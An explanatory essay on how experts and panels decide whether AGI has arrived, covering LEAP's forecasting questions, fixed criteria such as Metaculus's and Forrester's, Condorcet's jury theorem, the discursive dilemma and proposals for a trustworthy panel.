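LEAP asks its panelists to forecast the panel's opinion on AGI, and critics had already objected to an earlier question of this kind. In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

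*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the blogger titotal on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three questions that the report had run together. In an example close to titotal's, a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. If it happens, she thinks there is a 90% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a 20% chance that most will choose it by mistake. She also expects 90% of the panelists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second.

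| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is it that the panel will mostly choose "rapid"? | 36% (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20) |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule |

The last answer depends on scoring because she has to give one number for two very different outcomes. If the institute penalises the square of her error, large misses are penalised heavily, and her best answer is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, 36%. If it penalises the size of her error, her best answer is the more likely outcome, 20%. titotal doubts that anyone worked this out during a long survey. At least one panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread the question. The 23% may therefore mix answers to all three readings of the question.

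The institute corrected the wording of its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the design on the grounds that it can check forecasts of the panel's vote by counting the votes, but can't mark opinions about whether progress was "rapid" as right or wrong, because people may still disagree in 2030. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, gave the example of a panelist called Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's vote is useless, but he may still be able to predict how his colleagues will vote. Karger added that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence.

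titotal accepted much of this but replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects a 50% chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel completely gives the same answer as someone who thinks the panelists will vote at random. The remedy titotal proposes is to ask for the panelist's own probability first and then add questions that the institute can score.

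This criticism predates the AGI question and only partly applies to it. For the AGI question, panelists give the probability of a majority, which is the second row of the table, so they no longer have to combine two outcomes into one percentage of votes. But the difference between the first and second rows remains. A panelist who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2040, but expects colleagues to take ten years to admit it, should answer 2050. So should one who expects AGI in 2050 and immediate agreement. LEAP's median is therefore a forecast of when experts will recognise AGI, which may differ substantially from when it arrives.

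LEAP's criterion isn't circular, however, because panelists who vote should be comparing AI with the written definition instead of guessing what other panelists think. The institute could start asking in every survey whether a system that meets the definition already exists, which would show how close the panel is to a majority.

### Fixed criteria and one firm's verdict

Forecasters can avoid relying on a panel's opinion by writing down in advance what will count as AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus settles its questions this way. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* says that the site's AGI question combines estimates from forecasters around the world into a continuously updated date. Forecasters predict whether a system will meet the stated conditions, rather than how convinced their colleagues will be. Someone still has to check the result, but checking stated conditions leaves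 much less room for judgement than voting on whether AGI exists.

However, a system can meet the conditions without being what the author had in mind. Suppose someone had decided early in 2026 that a score of 95% on ARC-AGI-3 would count as AGI. GPT-6 Astra would have passed on the more generous harness, although ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI. It would have failed on the standard harness, and the rule would not have specified which to use. The $100 billion test in the Microsoft agreement had a similar weakness, because profit depends on prices, competitors and costs as well as on intelligence. The test was also less objective than it looked, because the reported wording required systems with the "ability to generate" the profits, so someone would have had to estimate money that OpenAI had not yet earned.

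Forrester, a research and advisory firm, combined written criteria with its own judgement. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that acts autonomously towards goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached the competent stage.

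| Criterion | Forrester's finding on Astra |
|---|---|
| Building tools | Met: Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games |
| Learning new skills | Barely met: it learned during a session, but the learning did not last beyond it |
| Collaborating | Weak: it can clarify goals by asking questions, but does not adapt to a person over months |

Unlike Jensen Huang, Forrester had published its criteria 13 months earlier, so readers can check its reasoning. Its definition of AGI requires software that acts autonomously across domains, but it describes the first stage, "competent AGI", as working "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could apparently reach that stage without meeting the definition. Forrester also expected a first-stage system to carry out connected tasks over several days, but its published scoring doesn't include whether Astra did.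 Most of the evidence it cites comes from a single benchmark made up of games.

Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. That is fair for some definitions, but Forrester's own first stage sets such a low bar that many people who say AGI hasn't arrived would agree that Astra meets it. The firm sells advice on how to prepare for AGI, and the article ends by inviting clients to book a session. A larger panel might have noticed the gap between the definition and the first stage, or at least recorded a dissent.

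### When a majority is wiser than its members

The mathematical case for a panel comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that each of n judges has the same probability p of finding it, and that their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake tells us nothing about another's. If n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

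P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one judge. With 101 judges, it is right about 98% of the time.

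Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less reliable when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 2% of the time. This could happen to a panel on AGI if most of its members had last tried a model a year before the vote, since experts with old information tend to underestimate new systems.

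A panel's record might not reveal the problem. A judge who says "no" to every system is right until AGI arrives and wrong from then on, so even a hundred years of correct answers would not show whether that judge could recognise AGI. To use the theorem, we would need to know how often judges are right when the answer is "yes", and nobody has an undisputed example of AGI to test them on.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose 21 of the 101 judges follow the same report, which has a 60% chance of being right, while the other 80 judge for themselves. If the report is right, the majority almost certainly is too. If it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 80 must be right for the majority to be right, which happens about 28% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 71% of the time (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.28), compared with 98% when everyone judges independently. If 51 judges follow the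 report, they form a majority, so the panel is exactly as reliable as the report.

Experts on AI read many of the same papers and see the same benchmark scores, so some dependence among their errors is inevitable. LEAP's members still disagree a good deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Panelists evidently don't all copy one source, but their disagreement isn't evidence that their errors are independent, because two camps that each followed a favourite source would also disagree.

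The theorem fails more completely when judges use different definitions of AGI. If 101 judges all know exactly what Astra can do, but 60 of them have a threshold for AGI that it doesn't reach, the panel votes "no" by 60 to 41. Replacing ten of those 60 with judges whose thresholds it does reach would change the result to "yes" by 51 to 50, though nobody was mistaken about the system. Condorcet's formula doesn't cover this case, because "60% likely to be right" has no meaning until the judges share a definition.

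Even a shared definition can cause problems if it has more than one part. LEAP's definition requires a system to be both capable enough and cheap enough. Three judges could vote as follows.

| | Capable enough? | Cheap enough? | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the judges think the system is capable enough, and most think it is cheap enough, but most also think it isn't AGI. Every judge has reasoned correctly. Political philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The verdict can depend on whether a panel votes on each requirement separately or on whether the system is AGI. Under LEAP's rule, which counts agreement that AGI exists, the verdict here would be no. Under the Microsoft–OpenAI panel's undisclosed rules, it might have been yes.

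### What would make a panel worth trusting

The best argument for a panel is that no one can list all the relevant evidence in advance. The author of a fixed test can't know that engineers will build a harness that changes the score by 37 points, or that a model will have trained on similar questions. A panel can ask for a second run under different conditions, discount a result that looks like memorisation, and give weight to a failure that nobody thought to test for. It can also recognise when a system has failed one item on a list for a trivial reason. A fixed rule gives a clear answer in these cases, but almost everyone thinks that answer is wrong.

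A panel needs some freedom to judge the evidence, but it doesn't need to choose its own definition of AGI after seeing the system. It could adopt a written definition beforehand. Where people disagree about the definition, the panel could report separately on several, such as one limited to computer work and one that includes physical tasks. Whoever needed the verdict would then choose between them.

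The panel should also publish its members' names and interests. The United Nations does this for its panel on AI. Its page *Panel Members* shows that one member leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and another leads research at Google DeepMind. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave the panel knowing too little about the newest systems, but disclosure lets readers check whether the members with ties voted differently from the rest.

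The panel could limit the effect of shared sources by giving its members direct access to the system and assigning them different tasks to investigate, using problems the developer had never seen. An accountant could watch it close a company's books, and a biologist could have it plan an experiment. Members would privately record their votes and reasons before meeting, so that a confident colleague could not sway their first vote, and would vote again after discussing the evidence. If the two votes differed, readers could see what had changed members' minds.

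The panel should decide beforehand whether its verdict will depend on its votes on each part of the definition or on its vote on the final conclusion, and it should publish both. It should also be free to examine a system without waiting for the developer to declare AGI, which the Microsoft–OpenAI panel could not do.

A bare majority is a poor rule if much depends on the result, because a panel split 51 to 50 could reverse its decision when one member retires. A contract could require two-thirds agreement in two votes six months apart. That would reduce the risk of declaring AGI too early but increase the risk of recognising it late, so the parties would have to decide which mistake would be worse.
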